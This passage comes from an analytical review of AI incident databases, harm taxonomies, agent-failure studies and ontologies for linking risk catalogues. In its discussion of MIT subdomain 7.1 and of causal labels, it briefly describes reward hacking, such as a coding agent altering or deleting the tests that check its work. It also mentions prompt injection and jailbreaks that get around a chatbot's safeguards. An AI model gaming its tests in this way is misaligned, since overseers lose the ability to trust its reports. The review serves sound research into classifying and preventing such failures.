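Even so, the databases alone would have been much more misleading. The OECD's monitor had eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like a nearly tenfold rise. After the team removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. In AIID, the estimated number of harms rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all the increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms.

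The method works less well for deliberate harm. Attackers don't publish how many people they target, and most failed attempts go unreported, so exposure is very hard to estimate. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams. This is a serious limitation because fraud, scams and manipulation account for so many recorded incidents.

### Estimating what two databases both miss

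The overlap between two databases can give an estimate of how many incidents neither contains. Biologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and later catch a second group. If a fifth of the second group have tags, the first catch probably included about a fifth of the whole population. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains this method, called capture-recapture, whose basic formula is:

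*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *n*₁₂

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two samples, *n*₁₂ is the number of items in both, and *N* is the estimated total. Suppose one database has 400 incidents from last year, another has 300, and 60 are in both. The estimate is 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000 incidents. Together the databases contain 640 different incidents, so about 1,360 would be in neither.

The formula assumes that every incident is equally likely to get into a database, and that getting into one database doesn't make an incident more likely to get into the other. Incident databases violate both assumptions. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a feed that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day, and AIID's contributors read many of the same outlets. Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases' sources probably overlap substantially.

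Shared sources make the estimate too low. Suppose there were 2,000 incidents, but only 700 made the news and both databases rely on the news. If each database drew its incidents at random from those 700, they would share about 171. The formula would then give 400 × 300 / 171, or about 700, which is an estimate of only the incidents in the news. An analyst would conclude that the databases had missed only about 170 incidents, when they had missed nearly 1,500.

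Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If the analyst recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 3,000. This could easily happen with the OECD's monitor, because it groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit months after an accident can appear as a new event that matches nothing in the other database.

Published studies give some idea of the overlap, but they don't report the figure the formula requires, which is the number of incidents shared by two particular databases over the same period and under the same definition of an incident. *SoK* (May, Krüger and Leich, 2024) combined four databases, including AIID and AIAAIC, and selected 648 records about safety or security. Removing duplicates left 442, so almost a third were repeats. It also found that most entries in the three smaller databases were in AIAAIC too. Allmendinger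 and colleagues merged AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into 9,001 incidents, of which AIID and AIAAIC together supplied 2,872, or 32%.

Statisticians can relax the assumptions. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) uses a model that allows for dependence between lists and for some people being easier to find than others. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a related approach to deadly incidents at sea. It uses several reporting systems to estimate how many incidents none of them recorded and how many people died in those incidents.

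For AI, the most useful addition would be a list that doesn't depend on journalists. George Washington University keeps a database of AI lawsuits, which had 411 distinct cases when *Underwriting the Agent Economy* used it. Comparing it with AIID would be more informative than comparing two collections of news, although lawsuits attract news coverage and many victims can't afford to sue. Hospital safety reports or companies' internal logs would be better still, because they could include failures that no journalist or lawyer heard about.

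## Whether the categories record causes or only outcomes

Even a complete catalogue of failures might not show how to prevent them. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes an Arkansas state programme that pays for home care for people with disabilities. When the state introduced an algorithm that set each person's care hours from a health questionnaire, many people got far fewer hours although their health hadn't changed. They complained, but neither the agency nor the software vendor found the problem until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. The code handled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly, and had miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of the people in the programme.

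The symptom here is the loss of care hours. The immediate cause, the last step before the symptom, is that the algorithm produced too low a number, and the mechanism is its faulty handling of particular conditions. Someone who knows only the symptom can restore the hours by hand, and someone who knows the immediate cause can tell that the algorithm needs checking. But they would need to know the mechanism to predict which repair will work and for whom. Correcting the code would help people with the mishandled conditions, but not anyone who lost hours because the algorithm was stricter by design.

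The explanation could go further back, to why the vendor made the errors and why complaints didn't expose them. An engineer might stop at the code, while a legislator might stop at the lack of a proper appeal. Each has found a mechanism if their account predicts what would have prevented the harm.

### Two tests for a category

One test of whether a category captures a mechanism is whether the cases recorded in it respond to the same fix. Another is whether a single underlying process stays in one category or is spread across several. "Fever" fails the first test because antibiotics cure some fevers but not others, and it fails the second because the same infection can give one patient a fever and another only a cough.

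The fix in the first test has to be specific, because a broad fix can prevent failures that have different causes. Switching an AI system off prevents all of its failures, and requiring human approval would stop both an agent that misread its instructions and one that obeyed a command hidden in a web page. The second test requires someone to identify the process independently of the category, which is rarely possible from news reports. Most categories will satisfy the tests to varying degrees.

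### The MIT codes

In the journal version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues say the Causal Taxonomy sorts risks by their origins and the Domain Taxonomy sorts them by their effects. But the Causal Taxonomy's codes for entity, intent and timing don't record how a harm came about.

A coder would probably label the Arkansas case AI, Unintentional and Post-deployment, the same codes that AIID gives the Uber crash. But the fixes are unrelated, since the Arkansas system needed correct rules for diabetes and the Uber car needed to recognise jaywalkers.

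The codes do no better on the second test, because they depend on each document's wording. Two warnings about the same bug could be coded differently. A warning about programmers' errors would be Human and Pre-deployment, while a warning that the algorithm may wrongly cut people's care would be AI and Post-deployment.

The causal codes still have some practical value. If a harm is intentional, whoever caused it may look for a way around the fix. A defender should plan for that, but doesn't need to when the harm comes from a coding error.

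The Domain Taxonomy comes closest to naming mechanisms in subdomain 7.1, on AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Its definition mentions two ways training can produce such behaviour. In reward hacking, a model learns to score well without doing the task, as when a coding agent alters the tests meant to check its work. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a wrong goal that happened to fit the training cases. For example, an agent trained on game levels where a coin always lies at the far right may learn to run right, and then run past the coin when it lies elsewhere.

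These failures need different fixes. The coding agent's developers could protect the tests or grade the work in another way. A better grader wouldn't have helped with the coin, because the agent collected it in every training level and was scored correctly. That agent needed training levels with the coin in other places. Someone who knows only that a record is in 7.1 can't tell which fix to try.

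Harm from reward hacking is also recorded under several subdomains. If the coding agent's program passes the altered tests and then crashes for customers, a person classifying the incident who sees only the crash will choose 7.3, lack of capability or robustness. If human raters prefer confident answers, a chatbot can learn to sound certain when it is wrong, and its mistakes will go under 3.1, false or misleading information. A researcher who wanted to count harm from reward hacking would have to search at least three subdomains, and most records in each would concern something else.

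This is reasonable for a taxonomy of effects. It becomes a problem only if someone reads a rise in 7.3 as evidence that models have become less capable, when they may instead have become better at gaming their tests.

### Known and potential causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), one of those AIID applies to its incidents, records technical causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes it as three linked lists covering what the AI system was for, how its makers built it, and what technical fault led to the harm.

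An annotator works through the lists in that order. In one example, Incident 72, Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The system's goal, translation, is obvious from the news. The annotator next looks up the methods used in earlier incidents with the same goal, and combines this with expert knowledge of how companies build translation software. After settling on a likely method, the annotator uses incidents that share it to identify likely faults. An expert might suspect that the system was trained on too little Palestinian Arabic.

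Annotators mark each label *known* if it almost certainly applies, or *potential* if it probably does. They also link labels to supporting passages and can explain their reasoning, so readers can tell inferences from reported facts.

In the first 41 incidents, 49% of all labels were known, including those for goals, which are nearly always easy to identify. Each incident had an average of 1.2 goals, 2.4 methods and 3.8 failure causes. If every goal was known, only about 39% of the method and cause labels were known.

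Outsiders can rarely identify the cause of a failure, because one outcome can have many causes. Too little training data in the right dialect, a mistake in preparing the data or an unsuitable model could each have produced the translation "attack them". Only Facebook could tell these apart, by inspecting the data or by changing one thing and seeing whether the error disappeared. In Arkansas, it took a court case to find the cause. Pittaras and McGregor contrast AI with industries such as aviation, which have long required incident reports that analyze what went wrong.

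Annotators who use earlier incidents as a guide can also make one guess look like a pattern. If annotators attribute the first few face recognition failures to unrepresentative data, the next annotator will see those labels and have a reason to choose the same one. Ten such labels might provide much less evidence than ten independent investigations. The tags and comments help only if the people who count the labels read them.

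The labels that annotators feel sure of also tend to be the less informative ones. These are the most common technical failures on the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page:

| Known | Incidents | Potential | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalization failure | 24 |
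| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

"Misinformation generation hazard" mostly restates the outcome, and "generalization failure" means that a system did badly on cases unlike those it learned from, without explaining why. Several of the potential causes are more specific, and a developer who learns that the dataset was too small or left out an important attribute knows what to change. Annotators can be almost certain of a cause if its label is broad enough, but such labels rarely help a developer find a fix.

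### CSET's six pathways to harm

Hoffmann considers a wider range of causes, including people and institutions. The report sorts incidents into six "mechanisms of harm", three intentional and three unintentional.

| Category | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | A developer builds a system for a harmful purpose | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
| AI misuse | A user does harm with a system built for other purposes | Forum users clone celebrities' voices to make hateful recordings |
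| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker makes a system misbehave | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards |
| AI failures | A system makes errors, malfunctions or is biased | The Arkansas care algorithm |
| Failures of human oversight | People who supervise a system don't catch or overrule its mistakes | Reviewers reject language tests that faulty software had flagged |
| Integration harm | A working system does harm in the setting where people use it | A scheduling tool gives Starbucks workers unpredictable hours |

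Hoffmann derived the categories from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already coded, then applied them to a random sample of 200 from AIID. AI failure was by far the most common category, with 89 incidents. In another 48, it was unclear from the reports whether someone had misused an ordinary model or used one built to do harm. An incident can have several mechanisms, which suits cases like the Uber crash, where the car's software and the safety driver both failed.

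Hoffmann finds that most incidents were unintentional, but this finding depends partly on a coding rule. When it was unclear whether a company had foreseen the harm, Hoffmann assumed the harm was unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. The rule is fair to the companies, since outsiders can't see how they made their decisions, but it also counts negligent and reckless cases as unintentional.

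Hoffmann also concludes that the risk of harm is only weakly correlated with a model's capabilities, citing examples of simple systems that did serious damage. These examples show that a weak model can be dangerous, which matters when laws single out the most powerful ones. Estimating a correlation would require measuring how capable each system was and how much people used it, and Hoffmann measures neither.

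No single fix would address all of Hoffmann's examples of failed oversight. A testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test. The software flagged 97% of recordings over three years. Staff still confirmed more than half of the tests as invalid, and the British government cancelled people's visas. Hoffmann attributes the staff's decisions to people's tendency to trust a machine's output. In another case, American doctors followed a risk score for opioid misuse because they feared losing their licences if they overrode it. In a third, driver-assistance systems returned control to drivers less than a second before a crash. Training might make the test reviewers more sceptical, but it wouldn't protect the doctors from prosecution or give the drivers time to brake.

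The distinction between misuse and harm by design also separates cases that came about in the same way. Two people could make the same deepfake with similar software, and the category would depend on what the developer intended the software to do. A regulator needs that distinction to decide whether to ban an app or pursue its users.

These categories are therefore pathways rather than mechanisms in the strict sense, and they are good for showing whose decisions to examine. The integration harm category even rules out better prediction as a fix, because a scheduling tool could predict customer numbers perfectly and still give workers chaotic weeks if its only aim was to cut costs. Hoffmann suggests the six categories as a starting point for companies that have to model risks under the EU's code of practice, and they suit that purpose well.

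### Symptoms and causes in agent traces

Agent traces should make causes easier to find, because they record the whole run. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks that required each agent to add a different feature to the same software. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. The benchmark then merged their changes and tested both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent adding both features.

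Khatua and colleagues label symptoms and causes separately. There are ten symptoms, including overlapping work, unanswered questions and broken commitments. GPT-5 labelled the symptoms in the failed runs, and human experts who labelled 50 of them independently agreed with it on 48. The team judged that causes needed deeper interpretation, so people assigned those by hand, in 50 failed runs:

- *Expectation* (42%): one agent clearly explained its plans, but the other acted as if that work wasn't happening.
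- *Commitment* (32%): an agent didn't do what it had promised.
- *Communication* (26%): the agents failed to share information or answer each other.

The paper reports 96% agreement on the symptoms but gives no agreement figure for the causes. The ranking of causes is also uncertain because there were only 50 runs. The standard 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 29% to 56% for expectation and from 16% to 40% for communication.

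It is also doubtful that all three are causes. When an agent breaks a promise, the symptom is labelled "broken commitment" and the cause "commitment", so the second label adds almost nothing to the first. The agent may have forgotten the promise, tried and failed to keep it, or lost the change in the merge, and each of these would need a different remedy.

In one case study in the paper, two agents were extending a function that groups items in a list. The first was adding an option, meant to be off by default, to treat "CA" and "ca" as different. The second was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines. The second agent added both options to its copy to avoid a clash, and reported that the first option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the mistake, and the task failed.

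Khatua and colleagues write that a single message specifying the default would have prevented the failure. This claim is useful because it names a fix that someone could test, but they didn't rerun the task with the extra message. They also report that the first agent had already stated the correct default and the second had announced the wrong one. The information that could have exposed the mistake was already available, so the agents might have ignored one more message too.

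They did test the general effect of messages by comparing runs with and without them. With messages, the two agents' edits clashed less often, but GPT-5's final success rate was 27.9% either way. The clashes were therefore a visible symptom of the failures rather than their cause.

### Testing a diagnosis by acting on it

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, connect each diagnosis to a repair and try it. They ran three multi-agent systems on 200 web tasks, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, and collected 536 failures. They condensed several of MAST's failure modes into four categories, extended one of them, and wrote a repair instruction for each:

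| Category | What the agent is told to do |
|---|---|
| Breaks a requirement of the task | Find an alternative that meets the requirement |
| Repeats itself or stalls | Take an action that makes progress |
| Leaves a problem unresolved, such as an error from a tool | Resolve the problem before continuing |
| Has a plan, action and outcome that don't match | Make a decision that removes the inconsistency |

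Rerunning a failed task is a poor test of a repair, because an agent's behavior varies from run to run. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and repeated each three times without changing anything. More than half of the repeats failed (85 of 162). A failed task can also succeed by chance when it is rerun, and a developer who had just changed the instructions would probably credit the change.

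A rerun can even produce the right answer without solving the original problem. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. They couldn't extract the weather records in the first run or in any of the reruns. In one rerun they answered 30% anyway, acknowledging that they were relying on general historical patterns, and the answer counted as correct on the benchmark.

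To reduce this problem, the team built a system that records a run and replays it exactly up to a chosen step. It then adds the repair instruction and lets the agents continue live from that step. An automated judge chooses the step and the category. The table compares one such repair with the alternatives.

| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step, without a diagnosis | 1 | 1.3% |
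| Intervene at a random step, without a diagnosis | 1 | 3.7% |
| Rerun with criticism from another agent | Up to 3 | 3.7% |
| Rerun after the agents reflect on their mistakes | Up to 3 | 4.3% |
| Rerun with no guidance | Up to 3 | 6.9% |
| Intervene at the suspicious step, with the matching instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

The diagnosis clearly helped. It worked nearly three times as often as the best alternative, despite having only one attempt, and it came first in all three systems. This is much stronger evidence than any agreement score that a set of categories is useful.

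The experiment doesn't show that the categories are mechanisms, and Luan and colleagues call them symptoms. The successful method differed from the random one in both where it intervened and what it told the agents, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment can't separate the two effects. A useful additional test would intervene at the right step with the instruction for the wrong category. If "make progress" rescued as many agents with unresolved errors as "resolve the problem" did, that would suggest the benefit came from finding the step rather than identifying the category.

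About 80% of the failures remained. Some of the diagnoses may have been wrong, but a correct diagnosis can also fail to help if the model can't do the task or doesn't follow the instruction. A successful repair therefore supports a diagnosis more than a failed repair counts against it.

Three people also labelled every failure independently. Fleiss's kappa was 0.62 for the main category but only 0.37 for whether an agent had repeated itself or stalled, which is surprisingly low for behaviour visible in the trace. Trying again is often sensible, so to label even this symptom, annotators had to judge when an agent should have realised that its plan couldn't work.

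The kappa of 0.62 also needs some caution. Pairs of annotators agreed on the main category 90% of the time, which, with that kappa, implies that they put roughly 84% of failures in one category. In the final labels, which a fourth person decided after reviewing the evidence, the largest category has only 38%. Either the fourth person changed many labels or one of the figures is wrong. In any case, the human agreement scores don't measure the reliability of the automated judge's diagnoses, which the repairs relied on.

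### Why record symptoms at all

Coders can often observe only symptoms. A catalogue that accepted only incidents with a proven mechanism would have left out the Arkansas case during the years when people were losing care, until the lawsuit exposed the fault.

Categories of symptoms are also enough for surveillance. Health agencies count patients with a fever and a cough because a sudden rise is a reason to investigate, even before a laboratory has identified the virus. A regulator that saw complaints about cut benefits triple in one state could also investigate before anyone knew the cause, and order a human review of the decisions in the meantime. Hoffmann recommends complaint procedures with human review partly because they limit the damage from errors that nobody prevented.

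A causal label assigned too early can do more harm than a missing one. Suppose an agent deletes a failing test and a coder files this as reward hacking. Perhaps training taught the agent to raise its score by any means, or the user may have asked it to "get rid of the failing tests". If the record keeps only the label, later researchers will count it as evidence of a training problem and may never look at the request. A record that the agent deleted a test would be correct under either explanation.

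Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, argue that good observable categories can lead researchers to causes. They cite the confidential reporting system for US aviation, which has collected more than a million reports from pilots, mechanics and others. But they warn that taxonomies often depend too heavily on what is easy to observe. The three AI incident databases they compared had plenty of information about where incidents happened and in which sector, but little about what caused them. They recommend recording a system's inputs and outputs, its training data, and changes such as retraining. Someone could later work out the mechanism from those details, whereas an entry with only "wrong decision, healthcare, Arkansas" would not be enough.

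### The same argument in psychiatry

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether to define disorders by their causes or their symptoms. Early editions of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook, built psychoanalytic theory into some diagnoses. The second edition attributed one kind of depression to an internal conflict or an identifiable event, so a psychiatrist who doubted the theory had trouble using the category. The third edition, in 1980, removed most such theories and defined disorders by lists of symptoms, largely so that psychiatrists with different views could agree on a diagnosis.

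A list of symptoms doesn't guarantee that clinicians will agree. In the field trials for the fifth edition, DSM-5, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and only 0.28 for major depression. Post-traumatic stress disorder had the highest kappa of the three even though it is one of the few diagnoses that require a particular cause, a traumatic event. Causes needn't be hard to code if they are events that someone can report. In AI incidents, such causes include an attacker sending the agent a malicious email, but not the agent having learned the wrong goal.

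In 2013 Thomas Insel, then director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argued that even perfect agreement on diagnoses wouldn't be enough. He compared the DSM to a system that diagnosed patients by their type of chest pain. Doctors could agree about the pain and still group heart attacks with indigestion. The criteria for major depression require five of nine symptoms, so two patients can share the diagnosis with only one symptom in common, and they may well need different treatments.

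The institute's alternative, the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), encourages researchers to start from basic functions, such as how people respond to threats and rewards, and study them across diagnoses. Researchers using an AI version would study reward hacking wherever it appears, including in records filed under unreliability or false information in the MIT taxonomy.

Defenders of the DSM reply that RDoC is a research programme, while doctors need names for the conditions they are treating now. Most treatment trials also recruited patients by diagnosis. Grouping patients by symptoms can also help researchers find causes. Nineteenth-century doctors identified general paresis, a form of dementia with paralysis, by its symptoms and the way it progressed. This gave later researchers a defined group of patients to study, and in 1913 they found the bacterium that causes syphilis in the brains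 of patients with the condition. Insel himself accepted that the DSM remained the best guide available for diagnosis, and described the two approaches as complementary.

This reply works well for AI incident databases, whose coders usually know even less about a system than a psychiatrist knows about a patient. It is weaker for agent traces, because researchers can do something close to returning an agent to an earlier point, changing one step and seeing whether the failure still occurs, as Luan and colleagues did. A psychiatrist can't do this with a patient. When a taxonomy of agent failures claims to identify causes, its makers can usually test the claim, and its users should expect them to.

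## Linking catalogues, and what happens when categories change

Suppose a developer finds a fix for agents that get stuck repeating themselves and wants to find records of the same problem in other catalogues. The developer needs a crosswalk, a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. A good crosswalk also shows how the categories in each pair are related, because categories with similar names can overlap without covering exactly the same cases.

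### Five kinds of link

*SKOS Reference*, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines five relations for linking categories in different schemes. W3C sets technical standards for the web, and SKOS is its format for publishing classifications that software can read. The examples in the table use categories from MIT, MITRE ATLAS, the US standards agency NIST and a catalogue by the technology company IBM, and are not W3C's own.

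| Link from A to B | What it states | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | A and B are interchangeable in a wide range of searches | MIT's fraud category, numbered 4.3 in the journal paper, and the same category numbered 4.2 on MIT's website |
| Close match | A and B are interchangeable in some searches | IBM's "Hallucination" and NIST's "Confabulation" |
| Broad match | B is broader than A | ATLAS's LLM Prompt Injection and MIT's 2.2, attacks on AI systems |
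| Narrow match | B is narrower than A | MIT's 2.2 and ATLAS's LLM Prompt Injection |
| Related match | A and B are associated, but not as broader and narrower | IBM's "Hallucination" and MIT's 5.1, relying on AI too much |

If A exactly matches B and B exactly matches C, software can infer that A exactly matches C. W3C does not allow this inference for close matches, because small differences would add up to what it calls "compound errors".

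For example, a search for chatbots' false answers would find many of the same incidents under IBM's "Hallucination" and under "Misinformation" in OWASP's list of security risks, so someone could reasonably record the two categories as a close match. A search for election lies would find many of the same incidents under OWASP's "Misinformation" and under MIT's 4.1, which covers disinformation campaigns, so someone else could record those as a close match too. If a program chained these links, it would treat hallucination as a close match for disinformation, and a study of propaganda could then include an incident in which a chatbot invented a court case for a lawyer.

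The possible error grows with each link. Suppose every category contains 100 incidents and each close match links two categories that share 80. "Hallucination" and MIT's 4.1, which are two links apart, might then share only 60. After five links, the first and last categories might have no incidents in common.

Broad matches support a weaker conclusion. Indirect prompt injection is narrower than ATLAS's LLM Prompt Injection, which is narrower than MIT's 2.2. A program can conclude that 2.2 is somewhere above indirect prompt injection in the hierarchy, but not that anyone has recorded a direct link between them.

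Exact matches are the most useful links, but also the most damaging when they are wrong, because software will extend the mistake to every category in a chain of exact matches. SKOS doesn't allow a pair of categories to be both an exact and a broad match, so software can flag the conflict if one contributor records an exact match and another records a broad one. Software can't detect the mistake this way if every contributor records the same wrong exact match.

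### From the source of a risk to its impact

A crosswalk usually links categories of the same kind, such as two types of harm. Linking a harm to whatever produced it takes other relations, which the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) provides. Golpayegani and colleagues built AIRO to help organisations document risks under the EU's AI Act. It has 56 classes, or kinds of thing, and 61 relations between them. Some classes describe an AI system and its use, including its purpose, its developer and the people it affects. The others describe risk, mainly through this chain:

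risk source → risk → consequence → impact

Poor data, for example, is a risk source. A consequence is the direct outcome of the risk, and an impact is the effect of that outcome on people, society or the environment. A face scanner failing to recognise a worker is a consequence, and the worker losing their job because of it is an impact. Golpayegani and colleagues distinguish consequences from impacts because ISO's standards focus on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act focuses on people's health, safety and rights.

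A control is a measure that detects, reduces or eliminates a problem, and users can attach one at any point in the chain. Better data would address the source, and an appeal process might keep someone from losing their job because of a failed scan.

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2022), in *AIRO*, applied an earlier version to VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to estimate how likely it is that a victim of gender violence will be assaulted again by the same person. The estimate helps determine who gets police protection. It depends on a questionnaire that victims answer when they report the violence, and some of the questions were ambiguous. Officers can raise the risk score, but according to an external audit, in most cases they trusted it despite warning signs. The model includes two risks:

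| Part of the chain | First risk | Second risk |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Poor-quality input data | Not recorded |
| Risk | Inaccurate predictions | Automation bias: officers rely too much on the score |
| Consequence | A victim at risk remains unprotected | Officers don't raise the score when they should |
| Impact | The victim is assaulted | The victim is assaulted |
| Control | Officers can raise the score | Not recorded |

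Someone could query this model for risks that could lead to a person being assaulted but have no control recorded against them, and the result would be automation bias. A flat list couldn't provide that answer because it would include "inaccurate predictions", "automation bias", "assault" and "officers can raise the score" without linking them. A reader might assume that the last item dealt with the whole problem.

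Automation bias undermines the only control, because raising the score helps only if officers are willing to disagree with it. A person can see this from the table, but a program would need another relation stating that the control depends on the officers' judgement.

The query finds gaps in the records, where "not recorded" means that the available sources had no information. The police may still have had a control that nobody described. The causal links also need care, because putting a claim in an ontology makes it easier to search for but adds no evidence for it. The 2022 paper says only that the questionnaire could have led to inaccurate predictions, while the model lists poor data as the source of that risk.

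### What AIRO leaves to others

AIRO provides the general structure, and a companion vocabulary, VAIR, provides 402 more specific terms. These include 118 purposes for AI, such as detecting cheating in exams. VAIR also lists 44 risk sources and 20 controls, but only 4 consequences and 5 impacts. A user could therefore describe a system's purpose in detail, but would have to add many of the terms for what went wrong.

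This imbalance makes sense given the competency questions that Golpayegani and colleagues chose. They wanted to identify high-risk systems, describe their intended purposes, document their risks and register them in an EU database. Because the Act's risk levels depend mostly on purpose, a long list of purposes is more useful for compliance than a long list of failures.

The team checked that the ontologies could answer these questions and used software to look for logical contradictions and common design mistakes. They also modelled an invented exam-monitoring system and two real cases from AIAAIC, VioGén and Uber's face check for drivers. The real cases they chose had detailed documentation, which most incidents lack, and they acknowledge that they used a limited set of examples. They didn't test whether two people would build the same chain from the same news story. That could be harder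 than choosing a category, since both people would have to agree on the risk, its source and its consequence.

AIRO also has few constraints by design. For example, it doesn't restrict which kinds of thing can have a risk, so that users can describe unusual systems. As a result, software has fewer ways to detect a badly formed record.

To make the ontologies easier to reuse, the team proposed adding their concepts to the Data Privacy Vocabulary, which a W3C community group maintains. The group had focused on personal data and EU privacy law, but it agreed to expand its scope. It created extensions for AI and for the AI Act, and enlarged its existing ones on technology and risk. A company could use the combined vocabulary to describe a hiring system for both privacy and AI rules. Adding the concepts also required people outside the original team to accept them.

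Few researchers have used this route so far. Golpayegani and colleagues examined 63 works that cite AIRO and found that 22 reused the ontology. Of the 58 works they examined that cite VAIR, 8 reused it. Only two studies had reused AIRO through the Data Privacy Vocabulary.

They also conclude that no existing ontology provides a holistic model of AI risks. Most of the others they reviewed cover narrower subjects such as bias, explainability or accountability. One, the Artificial Intelligence Ontology, has 444 concepts but no relations between them. They don't present VAIR as complete either, since an exhaustive vocabulary would require agreement among many more groups. Their view seems right, because AIRO has the relations that the MIT repository lacks, but VAIR has very few of the harms that the repository describes.

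### Two ways to connect catalogues

IBM built on AIRO to connect existing taxonomies. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) groups risks by whether they originate in the input, inference (when the model processes a request), the output, or non-technical matters. IBM has since added a category for agents. The accompanying software, Risk Atlas Nexus, includes nine taxonomies, among them those of NIST and MIT (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Atlas Nexus*).

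A user first describes a planned system, such as a chatbot that assesses patients' symptoms. A language model then suggests risks from a taxonomy the user chooses, and the user reviews them. If the user selects "Confabulation", the software displays its definition, related risks in other taxonomies, possible controls and relevant benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). The controls include programs that check a model's inputs or outputs while it runs, and actions an organisation can take.

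The links are useful, but users need to check what kind of relation each one represents. The Atlas's page on hallucination lists both NIST's "Confabulation" and OWASP's "Overreliance" as related risks. Confabulation is nearly a synonym for hallucination, while overreliance is about how people use a model's answers. A hospital could reduce overreliance by having doctors check a chatbot's advice, without making the chatbot more accurate. IBM's schema has separate fields for close, broad, narrow and related matches, so it can record this difference, but someone who reads only the list of related risks won't see it.

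IBM groups risks by origin, which can also make them harder to link to regulation. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), one of the taxonomies in IBM's software, points out that regulators usually organise risks by type of harm. Private data can leak because it was in the training data, because an attacker tricked the model, or because the model inferred it. A regulator might put all three cases under privacy, but a scheme based on origin could put them in three different categories.

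MIT avoids many of these difficulties by classifying different kinds of records under the same categories. *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that combines MIT's data on risks, incidents, governance documents and mitigations. A user can choose subdomain 7.3, for example, and see published warnings about unreliable AI next to related incidents and laws.

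The two approaches suit different users. Linking nine taxonomies directly to one another would take 36 crosswalks, one for each pair. Linking eight of them to the ninth would take only eight, but a program would have to go through the ninth to translate between any two of the others, which brings back the problem of chained close matches. MIT's method needs no crosswalk between its own datasets, but it works only for records coded with MIT's categories. A company with its own taxonomy would still have to map that taxonomy to MIT's or recode its records.

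Michaels and colleagues describe their pages as "co-location rather than synthesis". If the Uber crash and a law on testing AI both appear under 7.3, the page doesn't show whether the law would have prevented the crash. In April 2026, the Navigator still had no systematic mapping from risks to the measures that reduce them, though its makers were exploring one. AIRO can represent such a link directly, but someone has to enter it and have good grounds for it.

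### Who checks the links

Anyone can propose a mapping for IBM's software. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* shows how to store each link with its type, author, date and justification. In one sample row, "Violent Crimes" is a related match for "Harmful output", and the justification is that a person made the link. Recording the author and justification is good practice because a user who finds a strange link can see whether a person or a program made it.

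The software can also propose links, either by finding risks with similar descriptions or by asking a language model whether two risks might be related. Both methods save a lot of work, but similar wording is a poor guide when taxonomies use words such as "privacy" for different things. IBM says it is "essential" for a person to verify the links before adding them to the shared data.

The instructions don't require a second person to check a link independently, and the sample rows name only an author. Neither Bagehorn and colleagues nor Vejsbjerg and colleagues report how often two people would choose the same type of link. Testing this would take fairly little effort. Two people could map the same 50 pairs of risks without seeing each other's work, with "no link" as an option.

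MIT's links depend on how well the records are coded. One author codes each published risk, while language models code the incidents and governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents, most of them American. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes an early pilot in which the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The team also uses spot-checks, and a systematic validation study is under way.

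These checks have already exposed a problem with the subdomain "governance failure". The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model didn't label it reliably, so users should disregard the result that it is among the most covered risks. This is probably because every law about AI concerns governance, which makes it easy to mislabel a law as addressing governance failure. A person who saw hundreds of laws under this heading might wrongly conclude that legislators had paid the risk a lot of attention.

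### Linking a concept to a test

Psychologists face a similar problem, because they often use one word for several mental abilities or several words for the same one. The Cognitive Atlas, an online ontology that Russell Poldrack and colleagues introduced in 2011, addresses this by linking mental concepts to the tasks said to measure them. One task for working memory is the n-back, in which people watch a series of letters and respond when a letter matches the one shown, say, two places earlier. Concepts and tasks have separate entries, so people can agree on what a task involves while disagreeing about what it measures.

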